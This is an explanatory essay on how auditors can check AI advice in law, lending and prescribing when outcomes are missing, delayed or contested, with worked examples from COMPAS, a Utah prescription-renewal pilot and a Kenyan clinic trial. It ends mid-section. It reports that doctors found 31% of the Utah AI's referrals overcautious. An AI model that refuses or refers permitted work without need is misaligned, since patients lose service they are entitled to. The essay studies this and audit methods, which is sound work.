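# Auditing AI advice when no outcome shows whether it was right

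## Standards of correctness and levels of access

People and institutions ask AI systems for advice on loans, medicines, legal disputes and public policy. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to answer questions from large collections of text. An audit of AI advice systematically checks whether the advice deserves the trust people place in it. Some advice is easy to check afterwards. For example, a lender who approves a loan on an AI system's recommendation will find out whether the borrower repays. But a tenant who asks whether a damp flat breaches the landlord's duties may never learn whether the answer was right, because lawyers disagree about such cases and this one may never reach a judge.

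### Turning a claim into a test

An audit needs a claim to test and a standard to test it against. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make this point about robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change, in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. A test produces observations, while an audit judges whether the evidence is good enough to support a stated claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. The same holds for advice. The claim "This assistant's advice is accurate" cannot be tested until someone specifies which questions it covers, what counts as a correct answer and how many errors are tolerable. The claim "It treats clients alike" needs a different standard, a list of the differences between clients that should not change the advice.

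Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption and drops it only if the evidence against it is strong enough, so the choice of presumption decides who carries the burden of proof. Suppose a developer claims that no more than 5% of its assistant's answers are wrong, and an auditor marks 200 answers. An auditor who presumes the claim is true, and allows about a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it, will reject it at 16 or more errors. An auditor who presumes the claim is false, and allows the same risk of wrongly accepting it, will accept it only at 4 or fewer errors. An assistant with 5 to 15 errors would therefore pass the first audit and fail the second.

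Likewise, people can reach different verdicts on the same system if they choose different standards. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported racial disparities in its false positives, meaning people rated high risk who did not reoffend. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending in each group. Both sides relied on the same data, and Vadlamani and colleagues describe an auditing tool that confirmed both claims. The two sides disagreed about which kind of fairness the courts should have asked for.

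### Four kinds of question

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute had outcomes to argue about. An auditor of AI advice has outcomes to work with only for some of the questions users ask.

Sometimes the auditor sees the outcome in every case. If an assistant tells a farmer that it will rain tomorrow, the auditor can check the forecast against a rain gauge whatever the farmer decides to do.

Often the outcome is known only for some cases, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes could occur. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) uses the standard example of bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Statisticians call the resulting records selective labels. Similarly, when the parties settle a case, nobody learns what the court would have decided.

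A delayed outcome will be observable, but too late to inform the decision. If a legislature votes on a pension reform this year, a forecast of how the reform will affect people who are now 30 can't be checked for about four decades.

Finally, a question may be contested, meaning that competent experts defend different answers after careful work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) discusses the 1951 English case Garner v Burr. Parliament had made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the acquittal, reasoning that the law existed to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. Everyone involved knew what the English word means,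 but the two courts seem to have differed over how to weigh the statute's purpose against the principle that criminal liability should be unmistakable.

An auditor can treat the appeal court's ruling as the right answer, but that changes the claim under test from "the advice is legally correct" to "the advice predicts what the highest court will say". In experiments by Steging and Zbiegień, which model looked better depended on which court's rulings counted as correct. They trained models on fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where seven-judge Chambers hear most cases and a 17-judge Grand Chamber gives the final ruling in a few. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, models that learned from Chamber rulings scored about 14 on new Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models that learned only from Grand Chamber rulings scored about 0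 on Chamber cases and 19 on Grand Chamber cases. These scores are rough, because the Grand Chamber test had only 34 cases and results varied a great deal between training runs.

Philosophers of law have long argued over whether hard cases have a right answer. Ronald Dworkin held that in principle they do. An auditor can leave that question open, because even if Dworkin was right, nobody has a list of the right answers to check advice against.

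One field usually contains several of these kinds of question, along with many that can be checked without an outcome. An auditor can look up whether a statute exists, but there may be more than one defensible answer to how a vague phrase in it applies to an unusual set of facts. *Snell*, a US insurance dispute, depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", and Judge Newsom tried the question on a language model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that doing so assumes there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it.

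### Why some legal work is easier to check

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, divide legal uses of AI into three types of work. The first is information processing, such as summarising cases, translating documents and sorting requests for help by area of law. The second involves creativity, reasoning and judgement, such as drafting a court filing or mediating a dispute. The third is prediction, such as forecasting how a court will rule or whether a defendant will reoffend.

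How well people can evaluate these uses depends on whether there is a clear correct answer and whether the relevant information is available. Sorting requests meets both conditions, since lawyers can label each request and everything relevant is in the text. A court filing has no single correct form, and reasonable lawyers will choose different strategies. People may eventually be able to check a prediction against an outcome, but much of what drives the outcome is missing from the data, such as a defendant's intentions or one judge's reading of the arguments. Language models have improved enormously since the essay appeared, but the division between these uses is about how people check answers, and a court filing still has no single correct form when a stronger model writes it.

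The line between clerical work and judgement is blurry, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Redacting documents can require judgement, though it looks clerical. The parties in one US case, *Kaiser Aluminum Warrick v US Magnesium*, went to court over how much to black out. Some work that sounds like judgement can be checked from the documents alone. The US Social Security Administration has software that flags benefit decisions likely to fail on appeal, for instance because the adjudicator ignored a medical claim, and the claim and the decision contain everything needed to check this. A test can also be unsound even when there is an outcome to test against. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did. Many of the others had given the model the text of the judgment, including the verdict.

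Researchers often simplify hard questions until they have an answer key. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on language models in law. Nearly 96% of the studies on predicting judgments used classification, with labels such as guilty or not guilty. In most studies on checking whether a document complies with the law, the model had to answer yes or no, and only a few let it answer "unclear".

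An answer key with one answer per question can misstate how good the advice is. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguish ambiguous questions, which give too little information to settle on one reading, from vague questions, which do not show where to draw the line. They propose accepting any answer that is correct on at least one reasonable reading. Suppose 30 of 100 questions have two defensible answers, and an assistant always gives a defensible answer, choosing evenly between the two where there is a choice. It deserves full marks but would score 85% on a single-answer key. Guerdan and colleagues found the same underestimate in simulated data, and it grew with the share of such questions. The auditor has to list the acceptable answers before reading the assistant's, or the list could be used to excuse mistakes. The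 method also applies only to questions with fixed options, while most advice comes as prose.

*Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether models can label how later judgments treat earlier ones. A model that chose "criticized by" where the key had "disagreed with by" lost the point, though a lawyer might not call the answer wrong. A tighter standard sometimes removes this difficulty. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses a part of contract law where people agree that the goal of interpretation is to find the term the parties would have written, so the researchers could identify a correct answer.

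### Bias and noise

Where a correct answer exists, error has two parts. Bias is the average error, the amount by which answers lean in one direction. Noise is unwanted variation in answers to the same question. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the relation between them in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

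Suppose the rules entitle a claimant to $100, and an assistant, asked four times, gives $90, $110, $130 and $150. The average is $120, so the bias is $20 and its square is 400. The noise squared is the average squared distance of the answers from $120, which is 500. The two add up to 900, which is also the average of the squares of the four errors (10, 10, 30 and 50).

An auditor who did not know that $100 was correct could still work out the 500, but not the 400. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target, where the scatter of the holes is visible but the bull's-eye is not. They recommend "noise audits", in which people who do the same job assess the same case separately. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, but the actual variation was about 55%.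 For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is to ask the same question many times or in different words. One model's answers to the trampoline question fail that test, because whether it classed the installation as landscaping depended on the prompt.

Low noise is weak evidence of accuracy, because consistent answers can all be wrong in the same way. On contested questions, the error equation from the book *Noise* cannot be used. It "does not apply to evaluative judgments", as quoted in *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023), because error presupposes a true value. An auditor can still measure how much the answers vary, but has to decide whether that variation is unwanted. Film critics don't need to agree, but two tenants with the same facts who get opposite advice from the same assistant have grounds for complaint, even if a good lawyer could defend either answer.

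### What the auditor can reach

Asking questions repeatedly requires nothing more than the ability to ask them. Other methods need more from the developer, and three levels of access cover most of the possibilities:

- In an output-only audit, the auditor can put questions to the system and read its answers, and nothing more.
- Internals access lets the auditor read or alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers it computes while answering.
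- Access to training data and records lets the auditor inspect what the model learned from, including human ratings and written instructions, along with documents such as the developer's own test results.

An auditor may have one of these kinds of access without another, since a developer might open its files and keep the weights closed. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, and describe partial views of the internals as shades of grey. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, counts training data as part of white-box access, so two audits described as white-box may rest on quite different evidence.

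Most outside auditors work from outputs, and whether outputs are enough is in dispute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outside evaluators of the most capable systems rarely, if ever, received training data or model internals.

### A housing assistant

A city might offer its residents and council a housing assistant built on a language model. The assistant could advise a tenant on whether to withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs, or the council on whether to cap rents. In each case it gives a single recommendation that depends on several questions, which the auditor has to separate.

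| Question behind the advice | Kind | What the auditor can compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant: will the inspector who is coming next week order repairs? | Outcome seen | The inspector's report, in every case |
| Tenant: will my landlord try to evict me if I withhold rent? | Outcome seen for some cases | Court filings, but only for tenants who withheld |
| Council: will a cap reduce the number of homes for rent in ten years? | Outcome delayed | Nothing before the vote |
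| Tenant: is one damp bedroom bad enough to justify withholding? | Contested | The views of lawyers who disagree |
| Council: should sitting tenants gain at the expense of later arrivals? | Contested | Arguments about fairness |
| Tenant: does the law require written notice first? | A matter of record, no outcome needed | The text of the law |

The assistant's advice affects which outcomes the auditor sees. If it tells every tenant at high risk of eviction to keep paying, and they do, the court filings will mainly involve tenants it thought were safe. For the council's question, the auditor can't compare outcomes with and without a cap, because the city will have lived under only one of those policies over the ten years. The question about written notice may matter most to the tenant. If the law requires notice and the assistant doesn't mention it, the tenant could lose the flat even if the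 assistant reasoned well about the damp.

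## Auditing loan and prescribing advice against outcomes

A lender learns within a few years whether most of its borrowers repay, so loan advice is a good example of what an auditor can learn from outcomes. Suppose a bank is testing an AI assistant that reads each application and advises the loan officer to approve or decline it. The officer makes the decision. The auditor wants to know how often the advice is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for some groups of applicants.

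### Matching advice to repayment

The auditor starts by defining default. A common definition is a payment at least 90 days late within two years of the loan. Under that definition, a borrower who falls 80 days behind and then catches up counts as having repaid, as does one who stops paying in the third year. A bank can also keep a struggling borrower from being counted as a default by rescheduling the debt. The auditor should settle these points before seeing any results, because a definition chosen afterwards could favour the assistant or count against it. The auditor has to wait to assess loans less than two years old, since they have had less time to default.

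The auditor next matches each repayment record to the advice the assistant gave at the time. This requires the stored answer, the version of the model that produced it and the application as it then stood. Running old applications through today's model tests a different system, and the files may now contain information that nobody had when the bank decided. The auditor also needs to compare the loan's terms with the advice. If the assistant advised lending $10,000 and the officer lent $20,000, a default doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

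The auditor can then count two kinds of error: advising the bank to lend to someone who defaults, and advising it to turn away someone who would have repaid. If the assistant also gives a probability of default, the auditor can check its calibration. For example, about 5% of the applicants it puts at 5% risk should default, both overall and within each group.

An assistant can be perfectly calibrated and still have very different error rates in two groups. Suppose it puts every applicant at either 5% or 20% risk of default and advises approving only those at 5%. Suppose also that the bank lent to every applicant for a while, so the auditor knows every outcome.

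| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 5% risk (advice: approve) | 800, of whom 40 default | 400, of whom 20 default |
| Applicants at 20% risk (advice: decline) | 200, of whom 40 default | 600, of whom 120 default |
| Good borrowers the assistant advises against | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |
| Defaulters it advises approving | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, but a good borrower in group B is more than three times as likely to get a negative recommendation. ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS argued about a gap of this kind, so the auditor should say in advance which comparison the assistant has to pass. Real figures will also be less tidy, because if the true default rate is 5%, the observed rate among 400 applicants can easily fall anywhere from 3% to 7% by chance.

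### Comparing approved borrowers

The auditor usually can't work out how many good borrowers the assistant advises against, because banks rarely lend to everyone and nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. The outcome test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, needs repayment data only on the loans the bank made. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the members of that group who get loans should be unusually safe borrowers. A lower default rate among a group's approved borrowers is therefore a sign of discrimination against that group.

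This reasoning is about applicants on the borderline, but a default rate is an average over everyone approved. Suppose the assistant recommends anyone whose risk of default is below 10%, and the bank follows its advice. In group A, the bank approves 800 people with a 2% risk and 200 with an 8% risk, and 32 of these 1,000 borrowers default. In group B, it approves 200 people with a 2% risk and 800 with an 8% risk, and 68 default. The outcome test compares default rates of 3.2% and 6.8% and suggests that the assistant favours group B, even though it applies the same threshold to both groups.

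The outcome test can even identify the wrong group as favoured. Suppose the assistant relaxes its standard for group A alone and approves 100 more applicants from that group, each with a 14% risk of default. Group A's default rate rises to 46 in 1,100, or 4.2%, which is still below group B's. By the outcome test, the assistant still appears to favour group B, although it now favours group A.

Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. To avoid it, the auditor has to compare the riskiest people approved in each group, who have a 14% risk in group A and an 8% risk in group B. If the assistant gives scores, the auditor can identify the borrowers who only just passed, but there may be few. With 100 such borrowers in group A and 800 in group B, a measured gap of six percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13, so the auditor could not rule out equal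 treatment. Paired tests, such as Bowen and colleagues' experiment with mortgage applications, check for unequal treatment without repayment records.

### Applicants with no repayment record

Missing outcomes also make the overall default rate uncertain. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the assistant would approve 600 of them. The bank's officers, deciding without the assistant, had approved 450 of those 600, and 45 of the 450 defaulted, a rate of 10%. That rate may not hold for all 600, because the other 150 never got a loan. The rate among the 600 could be anywhere from 7.5% (45 in 600), if all 150 would have repaid, to 32.5% (195 in 600), if all 150 would have defaulted. Collecting more records like these would not narrow this range, because a quarter of the outcomes would still be missing.

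Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe the problem in general terms. Let Y* be the true outcome, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and let Z be 1 if anyone sees the outcome and 0 otherwise. The auditor's data contain only Z × Y*, which is 0 for everyone the bank turned away, whether or not they would have defaulted. Without an assumption about how the bank chose its borrowers, the data may give only a range of possible values.

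An auditor can still answer some questions with a range. If the bank can accept a default rate of at most 5%, the assistant fails even in the best case. Liu and colleagues also show how to test whether any possible pattern of missing outcomes would make an approval rule the best available. If none would, they construct another rule that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare and no less fair, however the missing outcomes would have turned out. They measure fairness by how similar the groups' approval rates are. An auditor could then report that the bank has a better option without knowing exactly how bad the current one is.

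To get a single figure, the auditor can assume that people who were turned away would have defaulted at the same rate as borrowers with similar files. Suppose 300 of the 450 borrowers had strong credit histories and 15 of them (5%) defaulted, while the other 150 had weak histories and 30 of them (20%) defaulted. If 30 of the 150 people without loans had strong histories and 120 had weak ones, the auditor would expect another 25.5 defaults, for a total of 70.5 in 600, or about 11.8%. The method requires some approved borrowers of every type. It also assumes that the officers knew nothing relevant beyond what is in the file, which is often untrue. For example, an officer may have turned down someone with a strong credit history who mentioned losing a job the week before.

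Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would have a stent or bypass operation. The models could learn only from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination. Among such patients, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among patients who had not had this examination, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting serious heart problems over the next 30 days. Scores below 0.5 mean that the models tended to rank safer patients as being at greater risk.

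Schubert and colleagues suggest that this happens because doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for the examination only when something else, such as the patient's symptoms, worries them. Among the patients they examine, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease. Part of the difference in scores may instead arise because the untested patients had no catheterisation result, so the researchers had to use a different outcome for them. But the same kind of selection could affect a bank's repayment records. If loan officers approve weak applications only when they know something reassuring about the applicant, the approved ones will make weak applications in general look safer than they are.

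Differences between loan officers can narrow the range. Suppose the bank assigns applications at random to two officers, and each receives 300 of the 600 people the assistant would approve. The strict officer lends to 180 of them, and 11 default. The lenient officer lends to 270, and 34 default. The other 30 have no repayment record, so the default rate for the lenient officer's 300 applicants is between 11.3%, if none of the 30 would have defaulted, and 21.3%, if all of them would have. Random assignment makes the two officers' applicants alike apart from chance, so roughly the same range applies to all 600. It is less than half as wide as the range the auditor began with.

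Comparing the two officers also helps an auditor assess borderline cases. From the same number of applicants, the lenient officer made 90 more loans and had 23 more defaults, so about 26% of the extra borrowers defaulted. An auditor can calculate this rate for each group separately to compare people near the officers' threshold without the safest borrowers distorting the result. This further assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. If they look for different things, the extra 90 loans are not simply the riskier ones. Both calculations also assume that officers affect repayment only by approving the loan. The results would be misleading if, for example, the lenient officer also phoned borrowers who fell behind and helped them catch up.

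The bank could instead lend to some of the 150 at random. If it lends to 50 of them and 12 default, the auditor's best estimate is that 36 of the 150 would have defaulted, which gives 81 in 600, or 13.5%. Allowing for chance, the rate is probably between 11% and 17%. This remedy relies least on guesswork about the officers, but the 50 have to accept the loans, and the terms have to be those the others would have received. It also has the biggest drawbacks. The bank loses money on the defaults, the borrowers who default may be worse off than if it had refused them, and the answer arrives two years later. A bank might accept this for small personal loans but not for mortgages.

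Where none of this is possible, the auditor can state an assumption and report what follows from it. If the officers had some skill, the people they turned away would have defaulted at least as often as the people they approved, or at least 10% of the time. If the auditor also assumes they would have defaulted at most three times as often, the default rate among the 600 is between 10% and 15%. A reader who suspects the officers were prejudiced rather than skilful can drop the first assumption, which brings the lower end back to 7.5%.

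### Agreement, errors and patients' health

An auditor of prescribing advice can check whether a doctor agrees with it, whether doctors who read the patient's records find mistakes in it, or whether the patient does well. Agreement is the quickest to measure, but an AI system scores higher for repeating a doctor's mistake than for avoiding it. Doctors who review records can catch errors the treating doctor missed, but only if the records contain the relevant facts. Patients' health matters most, but many people recover despite bad advice and some get worse despite good advice.

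Doctronic, a US company with a medical chatbot, compared its AI's diagnoses with clinicians' in 500 telehealth consultations. It describes the results in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Experts reviewed the mismatches and judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. An auditor who counted every mismatch as an AI error would have blamed the system in about 34 cases where the experts preferred it.

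### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI handles requests to renew prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national record of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances, and the AI is not allowed to start a new treatment or change an existing one.

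The agreement with the state reduces human review as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. In the last phase, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The benchmarks for the first two phases are about agreement and workflow, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask a doctor to step in. The review plan mentions clinical outcomes only in the last phase, as part of an annual review, though Doctronic must report any patient harm it learns about.

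In May the state published figures for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious. Together, these figures imply that doctors agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions.

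The state also gave a higher figure: in 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Out of 100 recommended renewals, first doctors accepted 91 and second doctors accepted about 6 of the other 9. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91 and questioned 9% of them, only about 83 renewals would have had the approval of both.

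Doctors often disagree, so it would help to know how often these reviewers disagreed with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, but gives no number. If that is right, the AI's disagreements with doctors look like ordinary differences of opinion, though both the AI and the doctors could still be wrong. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

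The reviewers also judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about a symptom, a reviewer might have no reason to suspect it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says a full medical record can contain information that a record of dispensed drugs does not, including recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings and notes from a hospital stay. It acknowledges that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. In Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, says patients' histories have often changed when they come back after six months. One of his examples is blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

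In the memorandum, the office argues in its defence that other ways of renewing a prescription don't draw on much more information about the patient. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors often can't see a patient's earlier records. The office therefore decided not to require access to full records. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several other drugs.

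There is little evidence yet about patients' health. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated their risk as minor to moderate at most. The office added that most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases. An absence of incidents is weak evidence in a pilot this small. Even if none of 250 patients had suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual 95% standard. And because a doctor approved each of these renewals before the patient received the drug, the safety record can't show what would happen if the AI worked alone.

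In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason applies only to the first phase, which Fierce Healthcare reported was still under way seven months into the pilot. The American College of Physicians asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. The company says the second phase will involve checking a 10% sample, but the draft agreement calls for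 a review of every decision.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz also told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many referrals overcautious. If it does, the 91% will apply to an earlier version, and the auditor will need new figures. The new approvals would come from cases the AI now refers to doctors, which are probably harder than the ones it already approves.

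More time won't necessarily show whether the AI is safer than a visit to the doctor. Patients choose to use it, and the memorandum lists the unknown effect of that choice as one reason the state can't yet judge the pilot's safety and effectiveness with confidence. People who are comfortable using a chatbot might be healthier than average, or they might use it because they have no regular doctor. To account for this, the state could offer AI renewals to a random half of the patients who ask for them, send the rest to the usual service, and compare hospital admissions and missed doses a year later.

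### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken part in a randomised trial of AI advice. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model to check the record while the officer is with the patient. It shows a green light for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a safety risk. The officer must acknowledge a red light before continuing.

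*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, non-randomised study by a team from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared care with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

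The randomised trial followed in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the results for publication in June 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had the tool for one patient might remember its advice when treating the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by an expert panel.

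The records improved again. Experts rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher.

Patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They concluded that the tool was safe and that any benefit was probably modest.

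The AI group had slightly more failures than the other group before the adjustment and fewer after it, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. If treatment fails more often at a clinic like that, for instance because its patients are sicker, the AI group's overall failure rate goes up even if the tool helps. The tool's estimated effect was favourable at 14 of 16 clinics, but an auditor who looked only at the overall percentages could have concluded that the advice did slight harm.

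Several things could explain why better records did not lead to clearly better health. Treatment failure was rare, so even a useful tool had few failures to prevent. A trial would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if it randomised officers instead of patients. The tool also responds to what officers write, so it may have led them to write fuller notes without changing treatment as much. For example, the trial found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics.

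Officers also often did not follow the advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving officers the tool, which depends on how they use it as well as on the quality of the advice. Someone deciding whether to buy the tool needs the results for patients, but an auditor will learn more about the advice itself from the experts' ratings.

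### Correcting the audit later

Experts decided which patients counted as treatment failures in the Kenyan trial, and the bank's auditor had to choose a definition of default. Treatment failure and default are also proxies for something harder to measure. A borrower can repay a loan on time by going without heating, and the bank will still record the advice to lend as a success. Outcome audits therefore depend on proxies and expert panels, much as audits without outcomes do.

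Their advantage is that later events can show where those judgements went wrong. If many of the bank's loans fail in the third year, the auditor can extend the two-year definition and rerun the audit on the same stored advice. In the Kenyan trial, officers with AI Consult classified 50% of the eligible patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Either the tool led officers to miss some people or the other officers flagged too many. The trial couldn't show which, partly because only about 5% of the people flagged had a diabetes test. Researchers could find out by testing all these patients a few years later.

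## Checking the parts of legal and policy advice that have a right answer

Experts who dispute a recommendation usually agree on many of the claims that support it. A tenant's lawyer and a landlord's lawyer may disagree about whether damp in one bedroom justifies withholding rent, but they will agree on whether a cited case exists and on what $300 a month adds up to. An auditor can check claims like these with only the assistant's answers and access to legal and research databases.

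### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose the city's housing assistant gives a tenant the following advice. The law and the case are fictional.

> You can withhold part of your rent. Section 12 of the Housing Code allows this, in proportion to the space you can't use, when a serious defect makes a room unfit to live in. In Harper v Cole, the court held that damp in one bedroom was enough. Your bedroom takes up 15 of the flat's 60 square metres, so you can withhold 25% of your $1,200 rent. Over four months, that comes to $1,000. Your landlord is unlikely to try to evict you.

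The auditor splits these sentences into claims that can each be true or false on their own. Before reading the answer, the auditor lists the issues any good answer should cover.

| Claim or requirement | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 12 exists and allows tenants to withhold rent | Read the code | True |
| The assistant describes the current version | Look for amendments | False: tenants must now pay the withheld rent into a court account |
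| Harper v Cole exists | Search a case database | True |
| The court held that damp in one bedroom was enough | Read the judgment | False: the tenant argued this, but the court decided the case on another point |
| Four months of withheld rent comes to $1,000 | Recalculate | False: 25% of $1,200 is $300, and four months makes $1,200 |
| The answer covers the decisive issues | Compare it with the list | No: it leaves out written notice |
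| One damp bedroom is a serious enough defect | None, because lawyers disagree | Goes to an expert panel |
| The landlord is unlikely to try to evict | Court filings, but only for tenants who withheld | Needs outcome data |

Both sources exist, so this answer would pass an audit that looked only for fabricated sources. But a tenant who followed it would keep money that belongs in a court account and give the landlord no notice. The arithmetic mistake matters much less, because at worst the tenant withholds $200 too little. The auditor should decide in advance which errors are serious and report those separately.

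Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake to a check. A database search catches citations to cases that don't exist. A citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case, catches citations to cases that a court has overturned. Only careful reading catches a real case cited for a point it doesn't support.

Software can do the first of these checks on every answer. The Free Law Project, the US non-profit that published Hicks's guide, offers a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. A citation the tool can't find may still be real, since the database might lack the case or the assistant might have got a page number wrong. A search result doesn't prove that a case is real either, since legal databases have had to choose how to represent hallucinated authorities (UNC Law Library, *Handling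 Hallucinations*, 2026). The auditor should therefore open the judgment itself.

An auditor can split up policy advice in the same way. Suppose the assistant cites a study to tell the council that a rent cap in another city reduced the number of rental homes by 10%, so this city, with 40,000 rental homes, would lose 4,000. The study exists and the multiplication is right, but the 10% fall was among homes covered by the cap. This city's cap would cover only 20,000 homes, so the same effect would mean a loss of 2,000. The auditor can correct the figure before the vote, although nobody yet knows whether a cap would have the same effect in this city.

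### Tests of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) checked whether the answers from three commercial legal tools were true and whether their sources supported them. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool searches a legal database and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Vendors had said that this method avoided hallucinations, or even guaranteed hallucination-free citations.

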